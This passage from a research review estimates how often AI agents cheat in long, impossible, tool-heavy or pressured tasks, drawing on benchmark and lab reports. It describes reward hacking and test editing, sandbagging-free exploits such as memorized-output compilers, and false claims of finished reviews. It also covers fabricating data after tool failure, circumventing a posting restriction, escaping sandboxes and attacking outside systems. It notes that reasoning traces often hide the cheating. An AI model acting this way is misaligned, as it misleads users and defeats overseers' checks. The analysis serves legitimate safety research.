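Roth and colleagues also found that hacking generally increased as the games became harder, for instance when they allowed fewer guesses in the word game Wordle. Zhong and colleagues found the opposite in ImpossibleBench, where models cheated more on the impossible versions of tasks that had originally been easy. Both results may arise because models cheat more when the shortcut is easy compared with honest work. Making a game harder reduces the chance of winning honestly but leaves the answer file just as easy to find. In ImpossibleBench, honest work fails at every level of difficulty, while a more complicated codebase can make cheating harder too. Consistent with this explanation, Roth and colleagues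 found less hacking when the planted exploits were harder to use.

### How often real assignments are impossible or vague

ImpossibleBench and Hack-Verifiable TextArena put a trigger in every task, so they measure only the response rate, not how often triggers occur. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. If a model cheats on impossible tasks at that rate, it will cheat on 2.7% of all assignments for this reason when one in 20 is impossible, and on about 0.05% when one in 1,000 is.

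The nine flawed problems in *EvilGenie* give a rough idea of how often such faults arise by accident. They make up 5.8% of the 154 problems, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 11%. The true number could be higher, since the researchers found two of the nine only when they reviewed the agents' work. But contest problems don't represent ordinary assignments well. They define their inputs and outputs more precisely than most requests at work do, which should make them less ambiguous. They also come with strict tests, which can be wrong, while many real assignments have no tests.

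Cheating is much less common on benchmarks that were not deliberately made impossible. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports rates of unearned passes mostly between 0% and 4% for recent models. On MCP Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 had ten in 295 and GPT-6 Astra had one in 184. The highest rate in these results was four in 48, for GPT-5.6 Sol on another benchmark. These low rates could mean that few of the tasks contain a trigger, or that the models usually respond to triggers honestly. Many of the samples are also small. For example, GPT-6 Astra had no unearned passes in 68 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but its true rate could still be about 5%.

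Some evidence from real work suggests the same trigger. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, it found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. They were most common when the model lacked the access it needed or when a fault blocked the task. A completion is a single output from the model, and an agent run can contain many, so the share of runs affected could be considerably higher. The figure also doesn't show how often the model was blocked and responded properly.

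Vague assignments are harder to count than impossible ones. Counting how often agents ask for clarification would miss every case where the agent guessed, and those are the cases that matter most here. To find them, a reviewer would have to compare the request with what the user wanted, which may not be clear from the request.

Impossible requests also occur in chat. A person can forget to attach a file or ask about a product that doesn't exist. One test in *why do models task game* asked models without tools how to use an invented command-line program. Across many models, those that cheated more as agents also tended to make up more answers to such questions. Both behaviors may therefore reflect a general habit of bluffing.

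Agents may still meet impossible or vague assignments more often than chat models do, because their tasks can depend on files, tests, permissions and other software, any of which may be missing or wrong. A chat answer often depends only on the question. Vagueness may also do more harm when an agent works alone. A chat user who sees that the model has misunderstood can rephrase the question at once, but an agent may work from a misunderstanding for an hour before anyone looks. However, none of the studies above compares how often chat requests and agent assignments are impossible or vague.

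## Long tasks give more occasions to go wrong

An agent that works for hours takes many more steps than a chat assistant answering a question, and it can misbehave at any of them. It can also lose track of a rule or have more work left than it can finish, which rarely happens in short runs.

### The arithmetic of many steps

A step is a single action, such as running a command or editing a file. If each step carries an independent chance h of misbehavior, the agent gets through n steps without any with probability (1 − h)^n. The chance of at least one case in the run is therefore

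1 − (1 − h)^n

If h is 1 in 10,000, the chance is 0.1% for a run of ten steps and about 3% for a run of 300. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 2,347 steps for its benchmark of very long programming tasks. At that length, the chance would be 21%.

A higher rate of misbehavior per task doesn't necessarily mean more misbehavior for the same amount of work. Thirty ten-step tasks also contain 300 steps, so the chance of at least one case among them is the same 3%. If a company replaces thirty short tasks with one long one, its rate per task goes up thirtyfold, but it gets no more misbehavior. Longer tasks add to the total only if agents do more work overall or the chance per step is higher in long runs.

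Steps in a real run are not independent, which can raise or lower the share of runs affected. Bad steps often cluster, because working around a test may take several commands. If each affected run contained ten bad steps, the same average of 1 bad step in 10,000 would affect only 0.3% of 300-step runs.

However, the chance per step may be higher in long runs. In Gui's experiment, attempts to find leaked answers clustered on the hardest problems, which may also take the most steps. Earlier steps can also affect later ones. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested did extremely well on single-turn benchmarks, but many drifted from their goal under pressure from the surrounding context. An agent could also inherit the drift from context it took over. Zhang (2026) points out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that false reports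 can spread too, because later steps and other agents rely on them.

The formula is therefore better as a baseline than as a forecast. If misbehavior rises faster with length than the formula predicts, something about long runs must be raising the chance of misbehavior at each step.

### Instructions that fade

An agent usually gets its instructions at the start of a task. After a few hundred steps, the commands and output that follow those instructions may run to tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments a model reads).

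*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tested the effect of this distance. Models worked through a realistic debugging conversation under eight rules. Three required the model to do something, such as begin with a status label, and five prohibited something. When one version of the conversation included about 10,000 extra tokens of harmless technical definitions, the models broke the prohibitions more often but still added the status label nearly 100% of the time. The difference between the two kinds of rule was significant in three of the four models with data on individual rules, and absent in the fourth, Gemma 4 31B.

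Most rules against cheating are prohibitions, such as "do not edit the tests". Ludwig and colleagues found that a list of forbidden sources greatly reduced shortcut attempts. If agents become less likely to follow such rules as a run goes on, as they do with other prohibitions, the rules will protect users least in the longest runs. This decline may also be hard to notice, since a supervisor who sees the status label in every message might assume that the agent is still following the other rules.

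*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes similar losses in web, operating-system and database work. For example, a web agent may stop following an instruction to use a project's main branch because the instruction has dropped out of its active context or a later subgoal has replaced it. The agent can still finish the task. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) isolates cases where an agent finishes its task even though an earlier safety rule no longer affects its behavior. A test that scores only completion would count these cases as successes.

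Some forgetting comes from the software around the model. When a run outgrows the amount of text the model can read at once, this software usually replaces the older part with a summary. A bad summary can lose the rules the agent was given, and it can also make the run longer. *T1* (2026) reports a training run in which 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed because of a mismatched setting, leaving the agents with only a short fragment of their history. The agents repeated finished work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30.

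Forgetting a rule removes a restraint on reward hacking and deception, though it is neither in itself. For example, an agent that has forgotten an instruction not to edit a test has one less reason not to do it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training to improve this produced a model that stayed aligned for longer.

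### Persistence after a block

OpenAI learned this from an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. While a limited group of employees was using it, OpenAI found through monitoring that the model behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had not caught, and paused access.

Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. In one case, it had instructions to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat system, but submissions to the benchmark were supposed to be public. It spent an hour finding a way past the restriction and then submitted its results publicly. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. In another case, the model tried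 to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was supposed to solve, which is a form of reward hacking.

A persistent agent keeps taking steps after it is blocked instead of giving up, and at that point honest progress is difficult and the chance of misbehavior per step is probably highest. Short tests can miss this misbehavior. In the Slack case, a test that ended after half an hour would have found no public submission by either the old models or the new one. OpenAI concludes that tests should match real use in run length as well as in the kind of task.

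OpenAI also found that checking one action at a time was not enough, because each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something the user would not have approved. It built a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks before its July 2026 account.

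OpenAI doesn't report how many runs or incidents there were, so we can't calculate a rate. Its account does show that a new model can respond differently to a trigger that earlier models also met, because it keeps working for longer.

### More code than the tests cover

Long programming tasks also produce more code, so there is more that tests can miss. *SpecBench* evaluates agents on writing 30 programs from scratch. The reference versions range from about 1,500 lines for a program that reads JSON, a common data format, to about 110,000 for the core of an operating system.

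The agent can see the tests that check each feature separately, but the tests that check features in combination are hidden. For a database, one visible test might check joining two tables and another might check grouping rows, while a hidden test might require both in one query. The written specification requires such combinations. The benchmark measures reward hacking as the gap between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests.

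The agents passed nearly all the visible tests regardless of program size. The largest gap was 21 percentage points among programs under 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 among those over 25,000 lines. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size. The fit is loose, with an R² of 0.21, so some programs had gaps much larger or smaller than their size would predict.

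Part of this growth may come from how the benchmark allots its tests, as the following averages suggest.

| Size of reference program | Tasks | Average lines of code | Average visible tests | Lines per visible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 96 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 209 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 844 |

The largest programs have about nine times as much code as the smallest but almost the same number of visible tests. The gap might widen less in a real project whose tests grow along with its code.

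Honest bugs also contribute to the gap. But one agent clearly cheated when asked to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. It submitted a table of memorized outputs that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, it had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search software directing the agent kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests.

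Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent built features that worked separately but failed together, which *SpecBench* describes as not deliberate. Stronger models had smaller gaps, as we would expect if much of the gap reflects a lack of skill. Adding visible tests for combinations of features reduced the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, increased it on the C compiler by 25 points, and made little difference on several other tasks. If the agents had merely been ignoring whatever the tests left out, more tests should have helped more consistently.

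A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision had a gap of 14.5 points, even though its developers had not used *SpecBench*. Almost all of the gap arose because the compiler accepted invalid programs that its test suite didn't cover. Autonomous agents using one of the search methods had a median gap of 55 points on the same task. A gap of 10 or 20 points is therefore weak evidence of cheating, and even a much larger one may reflect poor design.

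*SpecBench* gives good evidence that passing the visible tests is a less reliable sign that a program works as programs grow, but only weak evidence that agents cheat more on larger ones. The distinction matters less to a user who can't read all the code, because in both cases the program passes the tests but doesn't work.

An earlier study by the same team, in the paper's appendix, varied the number of steps instead of the size of the program. Agents repeatedly revised code for graphics processors to make it faster. The gap between success on the narrow speed test they could see and success in full training workloads grew from 26.4% of tasks after ten steps to 57.8% after 100. If each step had carried the same independent chance of going wrong, the gap would have reached about 95%. The slower rise suggests that some tasks were much easier to exploit than others, so extra steps mattered less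 once the easy ones had gone wrong. Here too, some failures may have been honest attempts that didn't carry over to the full workloads.

### When the work is too large to finish

Desai and colleagues looked directly for cheating. Their 20 tasks include building a working copy of Slack and rewriting Kubernetes, a large system for running software across many computers, in another programming language. They estimate that a human expert would need 40 to 400 hours per task. The agents had two to ten hours but were not told the limit, and every combination of model and software completed less than 30% of its attempts.

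A language model then helped audit all 1,300 runs for exploits. In 13.8% of them, the agent took at least one step toward cheating, such as probing the grading system. In 10.2%, or 132 runs, the submitted work contained a clear attempt to bypass the grader. Agents attempted to cheat on 15 of the 20 tasks and submitted an exploit on ten. The problem therefore wasn't confined to a few badly built tasks, although attempts were most common on tasks that involved recreating existing software.

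None of the 132 exploits earned any reward. This reflects the strength of the defenses, which the team had improved by having other agents attack the tasks before release. The audit can miss cheating that leaves no trace, so the true rates may be higher.

Long tasks may give agents more opportunity and reason to cheat. The agent has hours to inspect its surroundings, and some of the exploits took more than 30 or 40 steps, which a short task might not allow. Larger projects also need more complicated graders, which have more potential weaknesses. Attempted exploits used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task. In one run, the agent worked for about 25 steps, decided that the full job was infeasible, and turned to cheating. A task that is too large for the agent can thus have much the same effect as an impossible one, even if it is possible in principle.

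On the same tasks, GPT-5.5 submitted an exploit in 26.0% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0%, compared with 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 submitted an exploit in 52 of the 57 runs where it attempted one. Opus 4.8 attempted exploits in nine of its 100 runs but submitted one in only a single run.

These rates are high per task, but the tasks are very long. If the 13.8% were spread evenly over 40 hours of expert work, the chance of an attempt to cheat would be about 0.4% per hour of assigned work. Over 400 hours, it would be about 0.04% per hour. An agent that tried to cheat on one in every 250 one-hour tasks would match the higher hourly rate. The rate per hour of finished work would be higher, because the agents left most tasks incomplete. Without short versions of the same tasks for comparison, the effect of length can't be separated from that of difficulty.

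### Claiming to have finished

An agent with too much work can also do part of it and report that it did all of it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a benchmark that measures how often this happens. Agents had to review between 100 and 519 files, for example to check a payments service before release or to vet a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files together fit within the amount of text each model could read at once, so the work was feasible. The agents were also instructed to explain how they had scoped their review.

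The researchers compared each final report with the record of what the agent had read. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had appeared in the agent's context. Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The report falsely claimed a full review in 52.8% of these incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and disclosed it in 19.6%.

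All 12 models misled the user in more than half of their incomplete runs, from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it, so overlooking a few files does not fully explain the false claims.

The unread files often contained defects that the researchers had planted, such as a backup job that failed while reporting success. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew that the remaining files still needed checking.

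Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward the appearance of finished work. On an easy task, a model that claims to have done the work has generally done it. As the task gets longer, doing it takes more work, but claiming to have done it remains easy. They didn't test this explanation. OpenAI had already trained models to admit failure on impossible tasks, but the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. Training a model to admit that a task is impossible may not teach it to admit that it skipped the tedious part of a possible one.

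A second experiment shows what happens when agents get more of the work done. The researchers either required or prohibited subagents, additional agents that the main agent can assign parts of the job to. Each condition had 600 runs, divided among six models.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that left a file unread | 57.0% | 32.5% |
| Misleading reports, among those runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
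| Misleading reports, among all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Requiring subagents made unfinished work less common, but it made misleading reports more likely when work was left unfinished. The overall rate of misleading reports still fell by about a third. If unfinished work is what triggers these reports, better ways of dividing up long tasks could reduce deception even if models became no more honest about the work they leave undone.

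The rates in ordinary use are probably lower. The researchers designed the scenarios to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behavior. That is some evidence that size and complexity matter, but the experiment didn't vary length alone. An omission is also less clearly deceptive than a false claim, since an agent may search for the relevant files without meaning to suggest that it read them all.

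False claims of success also occur in ordinary programming work. Zhang analyzed real conversations in which coding agents admitted that an earlier report had been false. Overstated success was the most common kind, ahead of misreported observations, misattributed evidence and faulty technical explanations. Dealing with a false report took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of recorded response and execution time. The analysis includes only false reports that came to light, and a user who believes a false report that a job is finished may never ask the question that would expose it.

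## Tools that fail, and tools that reach further

An agent that skips no steps can still give a false report if a tool it relied on fails. Tools also make shortcuts possible that a model could not take by writing text alone. Users usually don't see what the tools returned, so the model can misreport it.

### When a tool returns nothing usable

Suppose a user asks for an account balance and the agent calls a lookup tool. The tool might report an error, or report success but return a corrupted value. The agent can then admit that it couldn't get the balance, or give a number anyway. Williams and colleagues remark that "unexpected tool failures often induce misalignment" when explaining why a simulation of coding sessions should reproduce such failures, but they don't give a rate.

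*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 688 questions about fictional company records, and made every tool call return something unusable. The model was dishonest in 14.1% of cases, either giving a value the tool's output didn't support or declining for a made-up reason, such as a company policy.

How often the model was dishonest depended almost entirely on whether the tool reported its failure. The model was never dishonest when the tool reported an error, but it was dishonest 45.3% of the time when the tool reported success and returned a "redacted" placeholder instead of the value. Some of the answers counted as dishonest would mislead nobody, because they only repeat a placeholder or garbled characters as if they were the balance.

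*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) used longer tasks with real files and databases. The researchers ran four models 2,100 times with planted tool faults. The share of runs that ended in a confident wrong answer ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model. Across all four models, that share was 38.3% when the tool returned only part of the data and 15.3% when the system denied access to a file. In one run, the agent received half the rows of a table and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue, which was actually $48,750.

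An agent that doesn't notice the missing rows is mistaken but not deceptive. When Kaynar and colleagues told the models never to invent a value, wrong answers after a denial fell from 15% to 6%, but wrong answers based on partial data did not fall, which suggests that many of the agents had not noticed the missing rows. Wrong answers after a denial are better evidence of deception, because the error message is in the agent's record. The highest rates in both studies therefore overstate how often a failed tool leads a model to deceive.

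### A missing piece of software

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* examines agents that set up software projects so the projects' tests can run. Most projects need dependencies, which are packages written by other people. The researchers built four small projects, each requiring a package the agent could not obtain, for example because it was on a company's private server. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a substitute for the package or changed the tests.

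The agent system SetupX, running Qwen3.5 Plus, did this in all 16 runs without a rule against it. When the prompt prohibited substitutes and instructed the agent to report the problem instead, the agent still cheated in 15 of 24 runs, sometimes just after mentioning the rule. In one run, it noted that it was not allowed to create a substitute, then created one anyway and described this as "the expected environment setup". SetupX and a second system, Repo2Run, recorded most such runs as successes.

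The study also used a simpler agent, built to compare several countermeasures. The table gives the number of runs, out of 16, in which the agent cheated.

| Countermeasure | Qwen3.5 Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| Tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| General policy against reward hacking | 16 | 16 |
| General policy and reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| Policy that also bans substitutes | 14 | 3 |
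| Policy that also bans substitutes, and reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| Strict prompt to stop and explain | 3 | 0 |
| Strict prompt, and reporting tool that ends the run | 0 | 0 |

The reporting tool had no effect by itself, because neither model used it. Cheating became rare for both models only when the instructions specifically prohibited substitutes and told the agent to report the problem. Under the strict prompt without the reporting tool, Qwen3.5 Plus mostly avoided cheating, but 13 of its 16 runs continued until they reached the step limit.

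These are small samples from two projects, and a model that never cheats in 16 runs could still cheat about 20% of the time. Whether the countermeasures worked also depended on the surrounding software. In Repo2Run, they worked only after the study replaced the original prompt and stopped reminding the model at every step to pass the tests.

The rate of 16 out of 16 is weak evidence of dishonesty. Programmers often use substitutes for legitimate reasons, and the original instructions did not forbid them. The study also judged each run by whether the tests passed, not by whether the agent told the user about the substitute. The runs in which an agent broke an explicit rule are more worrying. The missing package seems to have been the trigger, since the agents correctly set up a similar project in every graded run when they could obtain its dependencies.

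### How often tools fail

The available figures on tool failure come mostly from benchmarks. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a set of investment-banking tasks, reports errors in 11.0% of terminal commands, 5.2% of calls to a tool for company filings and 0.3% of file operations. A related problem is tool calls that rest on a false assumption about the agent's environment. *StateMirror* (2026) found at least one such call in 43.9% of 4,398 coding-agent runs, and in 32.3% of the runs that solved their task.

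*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 real coding sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. The sessions contain 2 million tool calls, about 110 each on average, and more than 45% of the calls are terminal commands. If those commands failed as often as they do in *BankerToolBench*, an average session would include five or six failures. This is only a rough estimate, since the error rate comes from a different kind of work.

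Most of these failures probably don't provoke misbehavior. *BankerToolBench* counts any command that exits with an error code, which can happen when a test fails or a search finds nothing. It reports that agents recovered from most errors within the same run. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found similar error rates in the tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed and those it failed. Error counts also don't show how often agents meet situations that provoke misbehavior, because they miss tools that report success while returning bad data, which cause more false answers than reported errors do.

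### Shortcuts that need tools

Any model can invent an answer, but tools also let it search the web for a leaked one or break into the computer that grades its work. AISI tested whether five models would take such shortcuts during cybersecurity tasks. Each model had to find a hidden string of characters, called a flag, in a simulated network or program. The task required hacking, but AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the stated scope or broke a stated rule to reach the goal. AISI did not prompt any model to cheat.

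Another language model checked the record of every run for cheating. The rates below, from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, include failed attempts. AISI treats them as lower bounds because the monitoring model may have missed some cases.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
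| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports 475 runs for each model. With that many runs, the differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, but the difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't.

Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that were not the target, and probing the test software for the answer. The OpenAI models mostly searched the web or attacked other systems, while the Claude models more often got around the limits of their sandbox. According to The Decoder, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data, disclosed in July 2026 that OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face to get the solution to a benchmark.

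AISI's rates don't transfer directly to ordinary use. AISI normally allows internet access in its cybersecurity tests and turns off the filters developers use to block hacking, and it notes that the public doesn't get models in this form. A task that asks for hacking may also make further hacking seem more acceptable. And AISI did not compare models with more and fewer tools, so its results don't show how much broad access raises the rate.

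An agent's access may affect the consequences of its cheating more than how often it tries to cheat. When Ludwig and colleagues cut off network access, their coding agents tried to take shortcuts almost as often as before. An agent without network access can still search its disk for a leaked answer, but it can't attack another company's computers.

An agent can also need the same access to do its job. In one experiment, Kaynar and colleagues let agents change the permissions on files that the system had blocked. DeepSeek-V4 then completed 81.9% of the affected tasks correctly, up from 9.7%. The researchers count this as a successful repair, but if someone had restricted the file deliberately, the same command would bypass the restriction.

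### Tool use that the user doesn't see

GPT-5.1 did arithmetic with its browser tool and presented it as a web search, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking." A user might trust the answer more because the model seemed to have checked it online, though it had looked nothing up.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes calculator hacking as a habit that the model learned. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.4 Thinking* lists it as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which suggests that it also let the model answer without citing sources. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of the misaligned behaviors that OpenAI tracked across four GPT-5 releases. OpenAI later greatly underestimated how common it would be in GPT-5.4.

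Calculator hacking can happen even when the tool works and the task is short, so chat assistants can misreport their tool use too. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.1 write new replies to about 100,000 public chat conversations from 2023 and 2024, and calculator hacking appeared about as often as in actual use. GPT-5.4 misstated or invented a tool's output, a more general form of the behavior, in about 0.2% of its ChatGPT replies.

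However, agents make more tool calls that they could misreport. Williams and colleagues note that a typical agent run can involve hundreds of tool calls, far more than most users would read. A user may see only the final report, which could leave out a failed command, a substitute package or a rule that the agent broke.

Asking the agent what it did is not a reliable way to find out. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, the models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often said the action was allowed. AISI notes that this could be a genuine misunderstanding, so these answers may not all be deceptive.

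The model's written reasoning is often no more informative. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because it decides when to reason in writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

### How tool results can keep a model honest

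Tools can also prevent false answers. An agent that misremembers a file name gets an error and can look up the right one, while a model that answers from memory may never learn that it is wrong. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, SetupX correctly restored components that had been removed from three real projects but were still available from public sources. Its tools gave it an honest way to finish, so it didn't need to invent anything.

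Tool failures are also easier for a model to handle honestly when the tool returns an explicit error. Sethi and colleagues suggest having software convert bad results into such errors before they reach the model. They also found that none of the nine agent frameworks they checked included instructions for handling tool failures. When they added a short instruction to begin each answer by stating whether retrieval had succeeded, dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. When the model stated that retrieval had failed, its answer was honest more than 99% of the time, so a simple program can use that statement to flag missing data.

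Tool calls also leave a record, which AISI used to find cheating that the models did not admit. Kaynar and colleagues automated part of this checking. They used a second, stronger model and ordinary code to check whether the figures in an answer appeared in the tool outputs or followed from them. The system also warned the agent about mistakes during the run and let it revise a rejected answer. It reduced confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%.

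The check helped least when the tool had returned partial data. Wrong answers in those runs fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because a total calculated from incomplete rows still matches the rows the agent received.

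## Pressure from users, deadlines and other agents

If a broken tool or incorrect tests keep an agent from finishing its task, the agent can still say so. Pressure is anything that makes saying so look like a bad option. A user may have complained about three earlier failures, a deadline may be an hour away, or a manager may have set a target. Pressure can also come from a colleague who seems to have succeeded by taking a shortcut, which makes an honest failure look worse by comparison, or from someone who claims the authority to approve the shortcut, which makes stopping look like disobedience.

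A single chat question usually involves little of this pressure. If the assistant doesn't know the answer, the user can look elsewhere. An agent's assignment usually comes with a condition for success, often with a history of failed attempts, and sometimes with other agents that depend on the result. These conditions are a reason to expect more pressure in agentic work, though this is inferred from how people organize the work rather than measured.

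### Repeated failure, threats and deadlines

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave five models 20 short programming tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification. Some agents got only the task. Others also read that they had failed repeatedly and drawn criticism, or that failure would lead to shutdown. Two Claude models never cheated. Among the other three, the cheating rate rose from 68% with the task alone to 86% with the message about repeated failure, but was 67% with the shutdown threat.

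The researchers had planned to test the two kinds of pressure together, and the combined effect was not significant after they corrected for multiple tests. They separated the two only after seeing the data, so the result for repeated failure needed confirmation. A larger experiment with the same tasks, reported in *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (Ozer, Demir and Akbas, 2026), gave it little support. The experiment compared 44 model versions, including seven from the earlier work. They cheated in 64.7% of runs without pressure, 67.2% after repeated failure and 61.4% under the shutdown threat. The model version explained 44% of the variation in cheating, while the task and the pressure together explained about 5%.

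Nine of the 44 versions cheated either every time or never, so the average understates the effect of pressure on the rest. Agents in the "no pressure" condition were also under some pressure, because they were told that the task would be accepted only if all tests passed. Ozer and Nti also tried making it easier for agents to report a problem honestly. They told agents to follow the specification, leave the conflicting test failing and explain why, and added that reporting such a conflict was an acceptable outcome. Agents didn't cheat in any of the 280 runs with seven models, even though half the runs still included the criticism for repeated failure. The instruction changed several things at once, so it isn't clear which part worked.

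Making cheating riskier had a less consistent effect. A note that a human auditor would review every file change reduced cheating from 97% to 75% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 57 of 60 runs to 26 for Kimi K3, but had no effect on DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.7-Plus or Gemini 3.6 Flash.

The same researchers also asked the models in conversation what they would do in various workplace dilemmas. When the models answered as themselves, they chose the shortcut once in 700 answers. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose it in 200 dilemmas, including those where it had to imagine human stress, yet it cheated in 103 of its 120 coding runs. The dilemmas and the coding tasks were different, so the gap isn't purely due to the difference between chatting and working as an agent. But what a model says it would do under pressure is evidently a poor guide to what it will do.

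*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested how 12 models, all now old, respond to deadlines and other pressures in 5,874 scenarios. The agent has two tools for its job, a safe one that always returns an error and one that works but that its instructions forbid. Up to 12 messages then raise one kind of pressure step by step. In the time condition, the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour. The other five kinds of pressure include financial losses, shrinking resources and threats to the agent itself. All six increased use of the forbidden tool. Using that tool is a broader failure than reward hacking. On average, the models used it in 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and in 46.9% by the end of the messages.

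This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of pressure, because the pressured agents also had more chances to break the rule. An agent without pressure had one round of up to 12 turns, while an agent that received every message had 13 rounds, and using the forbidden tool even once counted as breaking the rule. If the chance of breaking the rule were independent and the same in every round, 13 rounds without pressure would have raised GPT-4o's rate from 4.7% to about 46.5%, close to the measured 46.1%. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate rose by more than repetition would predict, from 3.7% to 77.8% instead of the expected 39%.

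The pressure messages may still have had an effect. The rounds were not really independent, since an agent that refuses once is likely to refuse again, and GPT-4o made more than 90% of its forbidden calls immediately after receiving one of the messages. A control group that received neutral messages for the same number of rounds would be needed to separate the effect of pressure from the effect of repetition.

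### Performance targets

A target can put pressure on an agent even when nobody threatens or criticizes the agent. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) introduces ODCV-Bench, a set of 40 workplace scenarios in which the agent can meet a target only by breaking rules it has been given. In one, the user wants an agent to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but the records contain only 30 who qualify and 25 whose lab result is just over the limit. MiniMax M2.7 decided that the 25 results were probably data entry errors and overwrote them with invented values that made the patients eligible.

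Among the 12 models, the rate of rule-breaking ranged from 0% of runs (Claude Opus 4.7) to 62.8% (Grok 4.20), with GPT-5.5 at 21.2%. Each scenario had two versions, one in which the user insisted on the outcome ("we must ensure") and one in which the user only mentioned that a good result mattered. Across the 473 pairs in which both runs were valid, agents broke the rules only slightly more often in the insistent versions (33.6%) than in the milder ones (29.4%). GPT-5.5 broke them more often in the milder versions.

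Since both versions include a target, the benchmark doesn't show how often the agents would have falsified records without one. The setting also mattered. Agents broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when checking experimental data for a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when doing nearly the same job for a grant renewal. Each figure is based on at most 24 runs. Li and colleagues state that the benchmark can't be used to estimate how often such incidents happen in deployment.

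### Claimed authority

*The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) gave agents seven impossible tasks from the conflicting version of ImpossibleBench and varied only what the agents read about them. Every agent read that the tests contradicted the task and that altering the tests was out of scope. One group read nothing more. A second also read that another agent had altered the tests without penalty, and a third that another agent's change had been blocked and reversed. A fourth read a forged message in which a "principal" gave permission to change the tests.

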